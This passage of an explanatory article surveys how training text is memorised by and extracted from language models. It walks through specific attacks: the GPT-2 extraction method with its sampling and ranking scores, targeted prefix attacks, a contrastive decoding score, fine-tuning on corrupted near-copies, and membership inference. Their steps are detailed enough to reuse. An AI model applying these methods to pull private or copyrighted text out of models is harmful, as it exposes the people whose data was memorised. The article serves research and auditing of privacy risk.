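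The proof starts from the fact that a model has information about a new example only through its training data. Its information about the new example is therefore at most a fraction ρ of its information about the training set, and ρ is small when two examples from the same cluster have little in common. Classifying the new example accurately requires a minimum amount of information about it. Dividing this minimum by ρ gives the amount of information the model must contain about its training data, and subtracting what it has learned about the cluster leaves the excess.

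In one problem, each example is a list of d numbers scattered around an unknown centre. The required excess memorisation is proportional to d/n, where n is the number of examples, so ten times as many examples reduce it to a tenth. The learner can average the examples, which cancels much of the random variation, and then keep only part of the average.

For the cluster task with fixed positions, the requirement falls much faster, in proportion to d/4ⁿ, so each additional example divides it by four. A fixed bit always agrees across examples, but a random bit has only a one in four chance of agreeing across three, so a few examples rule out most of the irrelevant positions. Feldman and colleagues also found algorithms that come close to these minimums, so the bounds are nearly as strong as they can be.

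With enough examples, a model can sometimes generalise well with almost no memorisation. In a third problem, each bit of an example is only slightly more likely than not to match the centre. A majority vote at each position eventually recovers the centre, and the model can then discard the individual examples. In a mixture of many clusters, those with the fewest examples account for most of the necessary memorisation. Memorisation may therefore be most necessary for data from people in small or unusual groups. Because differential privacy restricts memorisation, it is likely to reduce accuracy most for the same groups.

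Other theoretical results depend on the definition of memorisation and on how accurate the model has to be. *On Traceability in ℓₚ Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) studies problems with a convex (bowl-shaped) loss and counts an example as memorised if a test can reliably detect that it was in the training set. Every algorithm that uses its data efficiently must memorise a constant fraction of the examples to get the error below a certain threshold, but some algorithms can reach errors above that threshold without memorising any.

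*Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (2025) shows, more optimistically, that for the same class of problems, every algorithm that memorises has a counterpart that does not memorise and has comparable generalisation error. The counterpart randomly projects the trained model into fewer dimensions and rounds the result. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (2026) reviews these results and describes memorisation as "highly notion- and representation-dependent". A proof that memorisation is unavoidable under one definition may therefore not hold under another.

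### Does this explain the text that models reproduce?

A language model is also a classifier, with the next token as its label. Memorising the label at every position in a passage amounts to memorising the passage, so the theory has some bearing on extraction. But tests on Pythia by Huang and colleagues showed that most of the passages models reproduce are not singletons. Feldman's score can even be close to zero for such text, as the counterfactual score was for the templated stock-option notice.

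Memorising frequent text helps a model for a simpler reason. A software licence that appears 1,000 times in the training data will probably appear in new documents too, and a model that has memorised it will predict those documents better. In the full version of Feldman's theorem, getting a training example wrong adds more to the expected error on new data the more often that example appeared. Memorisation helps in this way only if the repetition reflects how common the text is in new documents. If a web crawler happened to save one private page 1,000 times, memorising the page would not improve accuracy on new text.

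The case that a model must memorise secrets such as card numbers is weaker. The theorems by Brown and colleagues show that a learner must keep irrelevant details when it cannot tell them from useful ones. A model trained on millions of emails has plenty of evidence that the digits of a card number vary from person to person and do not help to predict anyone else's message. The theorems do not rule out an accurate model that learns the format of card numbers without retaining the digits.

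*The Secret Sharer* supports this view, since its networks memorised the canary much more strongly when they trained on larger batches, but predicted new text no better. The amount a particular network memorises is therefore a poor guide to how much it needs to memorise. This result does not refute the long-tail theorem, under which forgetting an example may raise the error by only about 1/n, too little to show up in the test loss.

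The evidence that good generalisation requires memorisation is strongest for the labels of rare examples in long-tailed data, where Feldman's theorem and the image experiments agree. A model that memorises these labels will also have to store some outliers, unless it has another way to recognise them. For the full contents of rare examples, the evidence consists of proofs about artificial tasks, and less memorisation is required as the number of similar examples grows. Neither set of results shows that a language model must be able to reproduce a passage when prompted, or that deleting accidental duplicates and masking card numbers before training would reduce accuracy.

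## How can an outsider extract training data with queries alone?

Many models reproduce parts of their training text, even for someone who has never seen it, although a model can predict well without being able to do this. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants any training text, so they get the model to generate a large amount of text and then pick out the parts that it probably memorised. Carlini and colleagues introduced this method in their 2020 study of GPT-2, and most later attacks build on it.

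"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" attacked the largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and assumed that the attacker could see token probabilities. The researchers chose GPT-2 partly because its training data came from public web pages, so extracting it would do little harm. OpenAI had never released the dataset itself, so the researchers could not accidentally design the attack around it.

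### Getting the model to write memorised text

In their first attempt, Carlini and colleagues prompted GPT-2 with only the start-of-text marker and had it generate 256 tokens, sampling each from the 40 most probable. They generated 200,000 samples this way and sorted them by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the log-perplexity per token. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the model assigned every token a probability of 1.

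The samples with the lowest perplexity included the full MIT software licence and the user guidelines of Vaughn Live, a streaming site. All the memorised text found this way had probably occurred many times in the training data. The samples also lacked variety, and several hundred were copies of the Vaughn Live guidelines. Most of the false alarms were a single phrase, such as "I love you", repeated over and over, because language models give such repetition a high probability.

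To get more varied text, the researchers added two other ways of sampling. One changes the temperature, a number that divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. If the only two tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, a temperature of 10 changes them to about 0.52 and 0.48. If the temperature stayed at 10, the output would soon stray from any memorised passage, so they lowered it to 1 over the first 20 tokens. The model could then start in an unusual place and still follow a memorised passage once it reached one.

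The other method starts each sample with 5 to 10 tokens of real web text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This can extract passages whose openings the model would rarely generate unprompted.

### Picking out what the model memorised

Each of the three sampling methods produced 200,000 samples, for a total of 600,000. The researchers ranked each set by six scores:

- the perplexity of the sample under the largest GPT-2
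- the lowest perplexity of any 50-token stretch, which can reveal a memorised passage surrounded by other text
- the log-perplexity compared with that of the small GPT-2, which has about 120 million parameters
- the same comparison with the medium GPT-2, which has about 340 million
- the log-perplexity compared with the size of the text after compression by zlib, an ordinary compression program
- the perplexity compared with that of the same text in lower case

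The last four scores are ratios, which correct for how easy a text is to predict in general. Suppose that an attacker has three samples, with these invented sizes in bits:

| Sample | Large GPT-2 | Small GPT-2 | zlib | Small ÷ large | zlib ÷ large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One phrase repeated | 128 | 141 | 256 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Newly composed news story | 900 | 1,170 | 4,500 | 1.3 | 5 |
| Memorised error log | 300 | 1,500 | 6,000 | 5 | 20 |

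Ranking by the large model's figure alone puts the repeated phrase first. Both ratios put the error log first. The repeated phrase is easy for every method, since zlib can store it once and refer back to it, while the news story is fairly hard for all of them. Only the error log is far easier for the large model than for the others, probably because the large model has stored it. The small model learned general patterns from the same data but has less room for particular passages. (The measure of memorised bits by Morris and colleagues makes a similar comparison, but subtracts instead of dividing.)

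A large ratio is a reason to check a sample, but it doesn't prove memorisation, because a large model also predicts some unfamiliar text much better than a small one does.

### What the GPT-2 attack recovered

Three sampling methods and six scores make 18 combinations. For each one, the researchers removed near-duplicates and chose 100 samples from the top 1,000, half of them from the top 250. They searched the web by hand for each of these 1,800 candidates, and the creators of GPT-2 then checked them against the original training data. This confirmed 604 memorised examples, or 33.5% of the candidates. The table gives the number confirmed out of each 100:

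| Score | Plain sampling | Falling temperature | Web-text openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Best 50-token stretch | 33 | 28 | 58 |
| Small GPT-2 | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Medium GPT-2 | 38 | 33 | 45 |
| zlib | 59 | 46 | 67 |
| Lower case | 53 | 22 | 60 |

The best combination, web-text openings ranked by zlib, correctly identified memorised text 67% of the time. But the zlib score mostly found common text such as headlines and licences, and only one random-looking string. Comparison with the small and medium models found 13 and 10 such strings, respectively. An attacker looking for passwords or access keys might therefore do better with a score that has a lower overall success rate.

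Some of the recovered text came from a single web page, including the usernames of six people in a chat log and a 128-bit identifier. One random 87-character string occurred ten times on one page. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 for about 12 epochs, so the model processed that string roughly 120 times. These cases therefore do not conflict with the later finding that models rarely memorise a passage verbatim after a single exposure.

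Carlini and colleagues call their count of 604 memorised examples an extremely loose lower bound, since they had inspected only 0.3% of the samples. Their simple prompts also missed much of what GPT-2 could reproduce. Under greedy decoding, the model continued "3.14159" with 25 correct digits of π and "pi is 3.14159" with 799. It did not reliably reproduce any of the 273 examples found with web-text openings when given the same opening again. It reliably reproduced nearly all of them when the prompt contained all the text before the memorised part.

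### Checking a billion tokens at a time

By 2023, two ways of measuring memorisation had given very different results. The GPT-2 attack had verifiably recovered about 0.00001% of the training data, whereas discoverable-extraction tests, which prompt a model with real training text, suggested that many models had memorised about 1% of theirs. Either realistic prompts extracted very little, or they extracted a lot and researchers had no practical way to confirm it.

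Nasr and colleagues ran much the same attack on nine open models whose training data is also public. They prompted each model with random 5-token snippets from 100 MB of Wikipedia and generated a billion tokens from it. They counted output as memorised if at least 50 consecutive tokens appeared verbatim in the training set, excluding blank space and lists of numbers. They chose that length after looking for chance overlaps in news articles written after the newest training set. Apart from direct quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

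Scanning an entire training set for every snippet of output would take far too long. The researchers used a suffix array, an index that lists every position in a text in the alphabetical order of what follows it. For the word "banana", the sorted endings are:

a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana

To find out whether "banana" contains "nan", we start in the middle of the alphabetical list of its suffixes, at "anana". "Nan" comes later alphabetically, so we discard the first half and try the middle of the rest, "na". "Nan" comes after that too, so the only suffix left is "nana", which begins with "nan". Each step halves the list, so a text with a trillion positions needs about 40 steps.

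The results for seven of the nine models were as follows (the other two are versions of Pythia with deduplicated training data):

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Share of output memorised | Distinct 50-token strings | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 | 0.160% | 365,479 | 2.1 million |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 | 0.236% | 444,948 | 2.6 million |
| GPT-Neo | 6 | 0.220% | 591,475 | 3.6 million |
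| Pythia | 1.4 | 0.453% | 811,384 | 4.4 million |
| Pythia | 6.9 | 0.548% | 1,281,172 | 6.8 million |
| RedPajama | 3 | 0.772% | 1,596,928 | 7.2 million |
| RedPajama | 7 | 1.438% | 2,899,995 | 11.3 million |

The share of output alone can mislead, because a model that repeated one licence thousands of times would have a high share but reveal almost nothing. Counting distinct strings avoids this problem but overstates the number of separate passages, which must be much smaller because the strings overlap. A memorised passage of 100 tokens, for example, contains 51 overlapping 50-token strings.

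Nasr and colleagues extended the method to models whose weights are public but whose training data is not. In place of the missing data, they combined four public collections into 9 TB of text, whose suffix array took up 45 TB. The share of output identified as memorised ranged from 0.031% for a small OPT model to 0.789% for the largest LLaMA model, which has 65 billion parameters. These figures are lower bounds because they don't count text memorised from outside the four collections.

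The automated search found 165,628 distinct memorised strings in a billion tokens of output from GPT-2, one of these models, compared with the 604 examples found in 2020. Part of the difference comes from counting overlapping strings and generating more text. But the attack had hardly changed, and Nasr and colleagues conclude that the early counts were low mainly because checking by hand was slow.

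The difficulty of eliciting memorised text still limits what an attacker can extract. Even after several hundred billion tokens of output, the attack on the largest GPT-Neo missed most of the passages that the discoverable-extraction test had found.

An attacker without the training data cannot build this index for it, and must either match the output against public text or rank the output as in the GPT-2 attack. Nasr and colleagues showed that the zlib ratio still worked as a ranking score on output from ChatGPT, which they had to prompt differently.

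### Estimating how much remains

A model produces more memorised text the longer it runs, so any count depends on how much output the researchers collect. To estimate the total, Nasr and colleagues first considered a method that ecologists use to count fish in a lake. If ecologists mark and release 100 fish, and 10 of the 50 they catch later are marked, then about a fifth of the fish in the lake are probably marked, so the lake holds about 500.

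This method of estimating how many strings a model has memorised works only if the model is equally likely to produce each one. In fact, it produces some far more often than others, and the common ones appear in both samples. This makes the share of repeats too high and the estimate too low.

Good–Turing estimation does not need that assumption. In its basic form, the probability that the next memorised string will be new is

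number of strings seen exactly once ÷ total number of memorised outputs

If a model has produced 10,000 memorised outputs and 6,000 of them are strings that appeared only once, the next memorised output has about a 60% chance of being new. The researchers used a smoothed version of this calculation that also estimates the chance of each earlier string appearing again. They then simulated further outputs one at a time, updating the counts after each, to estimate how many distinct strings would eventually appear. The table gives these estimated totals.

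Those totals are still too low, probably because a short run contains little evidence about the rarest strings. For the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, the estimate from a billion tokens was 3.6 million strings. When Nasr and colleagues generated 500 times as much text, they found more than 30 million.

Short runs can also misrank models by how much they have memorised. After a billion tokens of output, the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia had produced more distinct memorised strings than the largest GPT-Neo. With much more output, Pythia began to repeat itself sooner, and GPT-Neo overtook it. An auditor who compares two models on short runs may therefore judge the wrong one to be safer.

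### When the attacker knows how the text begins

The GPT-2 attack was indiscriminate. In a targeted attack, the attacker has part of a document, such as the visible portion of a redacted record, and wants the rest. The attacker prompts the model with the known part, as in a discoverable-extraction test, but does not have the true continuation and must choose between possible ones.

Yu, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models*, tested extraction on the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. They took 100-token sequences that each occur only once in The Pile, gave the model the first 50 tokens and asked for the other 50. Their baseline sampled several continuations and kept the one with the lowest perplexity. It reproduced the remaining 50 tokens exactly for 37.0% of the sequences.

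Changing the sampling helped much more than changing the ranking. A temperature of 0.3 raised the success rate to 48.9%, while ranking by zlib compression raised it only to 37.1%. A low temperature makes likely tokens even likelier. If only two tokens are possible, a temperature of 0.3 raises the probability of the likelier one from 0.7 to 0.94. This suits a targeted attack, where the prompt already identifies the passage and any wrong token spoils the result. Ranking by compression probably adds little because all the candidates continue the same text and are about equally hard to compress.

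Newer ranking scores barely improve on plain likelihood. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) tested ten alternatives on the same task, with 20 candidates for each prefix. Likelihood picked the correct suffix 50.8% of the time and the best alternative 51.0%. Model size mattered far more, with success rates of 19.8% for a GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters and 70.6% for the one with 6 billion. None of these rates applies to ordinary training text, because the benchmark's sequences were chosen to be fairly easy to extract.

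About half of the chosen suffixes are wrong, so the attacker also needs to tell which ones are correct. A better score helps a little here. Al Sahili and colleagues scored each suffix by comparing its probability after the true prefix with its probability without a prefix. At a threshold that let through 5% of the wrong suffixes, 40.9% of the correct ones passed, compared with 37.2% using plain likelihood.

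Ranking cannot rescue a passage that the model never writes. Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, therefore make the comparison with a second model at every token instead of at the end. If the target model gives a token the probability p and a small reference model gives it q, their score is

p ÷ (0.75q + 0.25)

Suppose the target gives a common word a probability of 0.5 and the true next word 0.4, while the reference gives them 0.6 and 0.05. Greedy decoding picks the common word and departs from the memorised passage. The new method picks the true word, which scores 1.39 against 0.71 for the common one. The constant 0.25 stops the method from choosing tokens that both models consider very unlikely. With a plain ratio of target to reference probability, a token with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.00001 would score 100 and beat both words. In the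 paper's tests, the plain ratio recovered none of the passages that greedy decoding had narrowly missed.

Chen and Shokri tried the method on the last 10 tokens of training passages from seven kinds of text. When exactly one of those tokens was not the model's first choice, the method recovered 4.9% to 9.1% of the endings on average, depending on the size of the Pythia model. With two such tokens, it recovered less than 1%. A model can also sometimes produce the right ending without having memorised it, because 10 tokens is so short.

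The method also misses some passages that greedy decoding gets right. For the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, greedy decoding completed 10.5% of the suffixes and missed another 8.2% by one token. The new method kept 87.1% of the first group and completed 9.1% of the second, so it lost about 1.4 percentage points and gained about 0.7. An attacker would do best to use it as a second attempt after greedy decoding.

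The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a 2025 study by More and colleagues in which varying the prompts and querying several checkpoints of a model increased the risk of extraction. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) adapts the extraction attack to newer language models that can fill gaps in a text instead of only continuing it.

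### When the interface returns only text

All six scores in the GPT-2 attack use the target model's perplexity, so someone who sees only text cannot calculate any of them. Compressing the output or scoring it with a different model measures how surprising the text is in general, but not how probable it was under the target model. Chen and Shokri's method needs the probabilities of the most likely candidates for each token. They assumed an interface that returns the top 20, and found that they could recover fewer passages as that number fell.

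An attacker who receives only text from the model can still search for that text on the web or in a public dataset. This works only for training data that is also public, which is less worrying than private data.

An outsider can also repeat a prompt and look for passages that recur. If a model reproduces a memorised passage in one of every five attempts, 30 attempts will produce about six matching copies. Long passages that a model generates afresh will almost never match so closely. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models*, used this signal on Evo 2, a model that generates DNA sequences one letter at a time. Evo 2's weights and training data are public, but the researchers selected candidate memorised sequences from its output alone.

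They gave the model short openings of 300 or 500 letters, generated up to 30 continuations of 5,000 letters for each, and looked for groups of nearly identical continuations. They found 888 groups, and 85 of them (9.6%) matched at least 500 letters of training data almost exactly. In a separate test, ranking by lowest perplexity mostly picked out repetitive sequences, much as it had with GPT-2.

Agreement between outputs is weaker evidence for DNA than for prose, because related organisms share long stretches of their genomes. Only 22 recoveries passed the final filters, which required, among other things, that each match a single training record. Mao and colleagues then removed those with a close relative in the collection that supplied the prompts. This left 11 when "close" meant at least 99% identical, and 4 when it meant at least 98%.

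## How can a memorised output be told from a well-predicted one?

A model's output can match its training data without memorisation, because a capable model can also predict some passages it has never seen and copy text from its prompt. Cooper and colleagues measured the second effect in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They told the chat version of OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, to repeat the openings of Wikipedia articles word for word. It did so for 70.1% of 3,000 openings from its training data and for 70.6% of 3,000 openings from articles written after its training cutoff. Someone who tested only the first group could have reported this copying as a 70% extraction rate.

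The same mistake is possible with more serious methods. In 2024, Avi Schwarzschild and others proposed searching for a string of tokens that makes a model output a chosen sentence, and counting the sentence as memorised if the string is shorter. Using a slightly looser rule for success, Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token prompt for a famous 17-token quotation from hockey player Wayne Gretzky. But they also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the training cutoff of the model they tested, Llama 2 13B. The second prompt contained several words of the remark.

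### The dispute over what output proves

Morris and colleagues argue that generating a string is not proof of memorisation, because people can coax a language model into producing almost any string. Some researchers respond by counting a string as memorised only if the model produces it from a short prompt, or from the text that precedes it in the training data. Morris and colleagues reply that these restrictions still do not separate memorisation from good prediction, since a model asked to add two numbers can give the right answer without having seen that sum before.

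Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. For 151,598 sequences in that text, the model completed the second 25 tokens exactly when given the first 25. They then deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them.

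They then looked for near-copies of a few randomly chosen survivors and found some for each. With a much stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a sequence, only about 1% survived. Most of these continued an obvious pattern, such as counting in Roman numerals. When *Train Once, Answer All* repeated the experiment on a smaller OLMo 2 model, many of the completed passages were software licences and other boilerplate, which tend to circulate in slightly different versions.

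Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could exploit near-copies deliberately. They took a social-media post too recent to be in the models' original training data and made many corrupted versions, replacing about half the tokens with random ones. After fine-tuning on these versions, even a model with half a billion parameters could reproduce the original post. A search of the fine-tuning data for long exact matches would have found nothing.

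Cooper and colleagues reply that a near-copy of a training passage is, in effect, training data, so a model that completes the passage has memorised it. This is a good answer to the 40% figure. It hardly conflicts with the work of Liu and colleagues, who set out to show that exact overlap is a poor definition of training data and who also reserve "extraction" for completions that someone has traced to the training set. But near-copies do not explain the Roman numerals or the sums, which a model can complete by prediction alone. To rule out prediction, an investigator has to know how likely the model would be to produce a passage without having seen it.

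### The probability of producing a passage

A single greedy attempt gives only a yes or a no, which is too crude for that comparison, and it undercounts by missing any passage with a token that is not the model's first choice. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore measure the probability p that the model produces the exact suffix when it samples its output. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

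1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.01, 299 attempts give a 95% chance of success. For any small p, the number needed for 95% is about 3/p.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) report in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* that Llama 1 13B, given one 50-token passage from *The Great Gatsby*, produces the exact continuation with a probability of 0.1431, or about once in seven attempts. The greedy continuation differs slightly from the book, so a greedy test records a failure. Twenty samples would give a 95% chance of producing the exact text at least once.

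Calculating p exactly requires the probability of every token in the passage, and few outsiders can see those probabilities. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) reports that, among the interfaces it compared, GPT-5's and Claude's returned no probabilities, while GPT-4's and Gemini's returned only the 20 highest at each position.

### Counting near-copies

A continuation that changes one comma raises much the same privacy and copyright concerns as an exact copy. In the *Gatsby* example, the probabilities of the exact text and two near-copies add up to 0.3579, two and a half times the probability of the exact text alone. Scoring every near-copy is infeasible, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants that differ in at most two positions. Sampling also takes a lot of computation, since a reliable estimate of a probability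 near 0.001 requires about 100,000 samples.

The 2026 paper uses a version of beam search, which builds several likely continuations in parallel. At each step, the program extends every partial continuation with each of the 40 most probable next tokens, then keeps the 20 most probable results. At the last step it keeps all 800 continuations (20 × 40) and adds up the probabilities of those close enough to the true text. Closeness can be measured by the number of tokens inserted, deleted or replaced to turn a continuation into the true text.

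The 800 continuations are all different and the program computes the exact probability of each, so the sum can never exceed the true total. It may fall short, because the search can discard a near-copy. The calculation takes about as much compute as generating 20 samples. On Wikipedia text with OLMo 2 32B, it raised the share of passages that counted as extractable from 1.42% to 2.57%. A few passages with no chance of exact extraction had a probability above 0.85 of coming out nearly word for word.

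### Comparison with text the model cannot have seen

These methods measure how probable a passage is, but they do not show how probable it has to be before prediction stops being a plausible explanation. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues set that threshold by scoring similar passages that were not in the training data. Their procedure is a conformal test, which ranks a new observation among comparable ones:

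1. Fix the model, the prompts, the decoding method and the score, which can be the probability p.
2. Collect N control passages of the same kind as the passage under test, but written after the model's training cutoff.
3. Score the controls and the passage in exactly the same way.
4. Calculate the conformal p-value (which is different from the probability p):

   p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the passage) / (N + 1)

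5. Conclude that the model memorised the passage if the p-value is no higher than a false-positive rate chosen in advance.

Suppose three of 999 controls score at least as high as the passage. The p-value is then (3 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.4%, so the test flags the passage as memorised at a false-positive rate of 1% but not at 0.1%.

The last two steps amount to setting a threshold. With 5,000 controls and a rate of 0.1%, the passage must score strictly higher than the fifth-highest control. If the passage were of the same kind as the controls and the model had never seen it, the passage would be equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in the ranking, so its chance of beating the fifth-highest control would be at most 5 in 5,001.

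Comparison with controls keeps the test from counting a passage as memorised when the prompt simply asks the model to repeat it, because the controls score as high as the training passages. It also keeps the test from counting sums and Roman numerals as memorised, provided that the controls include similar material.

The guaranteed false-positive rate is an average over all the sets of controls that a researcher might have drawn. With a target of 0.1%, the true rate for a particular set of 5,000 controls will usually be between 0.03% and 0.2%. The guarantee also applies to each passage separately, so about five out of 5,000 unseen passages would pass by chance. Limiting the risk of any false claim among 5,000 passages to 0.1% would take about five million controls. A passage that fails the test may still be memorised, since a different prompt might bring it out.

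### Ten tokens and fifty

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data, dated 2021 to 2023, and 5,000 controls from 2024. With 50-token prompts and greedy decoding, the model reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the training passages. The false-positive floor, based on the same measure for the controls, was 1.84%. The model therefore achieves nearly a quarter of the apparent extraction rate on text it has never seen.

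With 50-token suffixes, the model reproduced 0.74% of the training passages, compared with a baseline of 0.04% on control text. That baseline comes from a single control set, which turned out to contain text from before the training cutoff, so the model may have been trained on some of it.

Long passages are also stronger evidence when the researchers use probabilities instead of greedy decoding. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a 10-token suffix must have a probability above 0.95 to pass, because many short continuations are easy to predict. A 50-token suffix needs only a probability above 0.0000089. After subtracting the false-positive rate, the researchers attributed 2.64% of the 50-token suffixes to memorisation, but only 1.06% of the 10-token ones. A study that counts short matches will therefore report more extraction but have weaker evidence of memorisation.

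The test also allows a fairer comparison of model sizes, because each model has its own threshold, which rises if the model gets better at predicting the controls. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the share of 50-token suffixes attributable to memorisation was 7.62% for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, 9.08% for the 13-billion model and 11.38% for the 32-billion model. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the share was about 3.7% for both of the larger models.

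### A census of four books

A copyright case usually concerns how much of one particular book a model has memorised. Cooper and colleagues paired each of four books from Llama 3.1's training data with a book that the same author published after the model's cutoff. They divided each book into heavily overlapping windows of 100 tokens, gave Llama 3.1 70B the first 50 tokens of each window and calculated the probability that it would generate the next 50.

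The threshold for each pair was the highest score in the newer book, rounded up to the next power of ten. First, though, they had to remove passages that the newer book quoted from older sources. Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model knows well. The last column gives the share of each older book's text that falls in at least one suffix above the threshold:

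| Book in the training data | Newer book by the same author | Threshold | Share memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none |

A probability as small as 10⁻²¹ can be evidence of memorisation because it is the product of 50 token probabilities, whose geometric mean is about 0.38. The model never exceeded that probability on any 50-token passage of the new prose in *The Secret of Secrets*, but it did so across most of *The Da Vinci Code*. *Killer Instinct* was in the training data, yet its scores look just like those of *The Secret of Secrets*, so being in the training data was not enough to put a book above the threshold.

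The census has no certified false-positive rate. Its threshold is the maximum from a single book, and overlapping windows are not independent observations. The passages just above the threshold are the weakest evidence of memorisation. Most of the text counted as memorised still passed when the researchers raised the threshold 100,000-fold, though the share of each book that counted fell to 55.6% for *The Da Vinci Code*, 46.4% for *The Hunger Games* and 28.4% for *We Were Eight Years in Power*.

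### Memorised text that nobody could extract

A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of producing it. At a thousand queries per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore count a passage as extractably memorised only if its score is above the threshold and a realistic number of queries would almost certainly produce it.

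For example, a 95% chance of extracting a passage at least once in 100,000 queries requires a probability of about 0.00003 per attempt. By that standard, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable word for word and 18.7% nearly word for word (allowing up to five token edits), although the model has memorised 68.5% of the book. Both extraction rates are for an attacker who already has the 50 tokens before each passage.

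The second condition depends on the attacker's method as well as the model. Cooper and colleagues also ran beam search on the book, using about as much computation as 20 samples per window. It recovered 10.4% of the text exactly, including 1.8% that random sampling would probably not have produced in 100,000 attempts. A better search method could therefore extract more of the book from the same model.

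Keeping the two conditions separate also clears up part of the dispute, because a company could be right that users will almost never see most of a book even if the author is right that the model has memorised most of it.

### How good do the controls have to be?

The comparison depends on the controls containing only new text. If some contain old text, they score too high and raise the threshold, so the test misses real memorisation. In the Wikipedia experiment, 12 of the 5,000 controls contained old text, and removing them raised the share of 50-token suffixes attributable to memorisation from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest setting.

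The opposite error, setting the threshold too low, is more serious for anyone accusing a company. It happens when the controls are harder to predict than the training passages would be for a model that had not seen them, and it makes the true false-positive rate higher than the stated one. For example, articles from 2024 used as controls often describe events that are missing from the data of a model trained on text up to 2023. The web also has many summaries and discussions of *The Da Vinci Code*, which might make some of its sentences easier to predict even for a model that had never been trained on the book. These differences probably matter less for 50 tokens of exact wording than for 10, but they still matter.

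Some texts have no good match. There will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, for example, so an investigator would have to use other detective fiction for comparison and report the substitution.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* that several apparently successful membership inference attacks had been tested on old training text and newer unseen text. An attack may do well on such a test merely by telling old text from new. When other researchers removed the difference in dates, the attacks often did barely better than guessing.

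### What membership inference adds

The strongest membership inference attacks compare models, so they do not need matched passages. Hayes and colleagues used one such attack, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA). The attacker trains many reference models, each on a random half of a dataset, so that about half of them are trained on any given passage. The attacker then checks whether the target model's loss on the passage is more like the losses of the models trained on it or those of the other models. This controls for how predictable that exact passage is, which matched passages can do only approximately.

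This method requires training many reference models. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and used 128 reference models for most attacks. Doubling that number improved the results by only 0.2%. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a randomly chosen training passage above a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

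When the models made one pass through an amount of data typical for their size, the attack's AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, which is better than chance (0.5) but not strong. The attack worked better when the models saw training data more than once. Against a 44-million-parameter model, its AUC was 0.620 after one pass through the full dataset and 0.744 after two passes through half of it, though both runs processed the same number of tokens. Against a 140-million-parameter model, it reached 0.797 after ten passes.

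For many individual training passages, the attack also had close to a 50% chance of being right, and a different random order of training could reverse the result. These findings are probably the upper limit for weaker attacks on models of this kind, and an outsider is restricted to such attacks because they cannot train 128 copies of a production model. The findings are less informative about text that occurs hundreds of times, or about models with far more parameters.

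Correctly identifying a passage as training data does little to show that it can be extracted. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 passages that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in the training data of the 140-million-parameter model. Of these, 713 were in the training data. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and calculated the probability that it would generate the next 50. Extracting the easiest of the 713 with 90% confidence would have taken about 230,000 attempts.

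Membership inference depends on how much training on a passage changed its probability, whereas extraction depends on how high the probability ended up. If training raises a passage's probability from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻²⁰, an attacker with good reference models can easily tell that it was in the data, but the passage is still too improbable for the model to produce in practice. The reverse can happen with a famous speech that appears many times in the data. Removing one copy hardly changes the model, so an attack aimed at that copy finds nothing, even though the model recites the speech on request.

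In *Beyond Indistinguishability*, Liu and colleagues prove that, in general, neither membership inference risk nor extraction risk limits the other. A developer who shows that membership inference fails on a model has therefore not shown that its training text is safe from extraction. They propose measuring extraction risk directly, as the expected number of queries any black-box attacker would need before the model outputs a protected passage of a given length.

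## How much text can be extracted from large language models, and do safeguards stop it?

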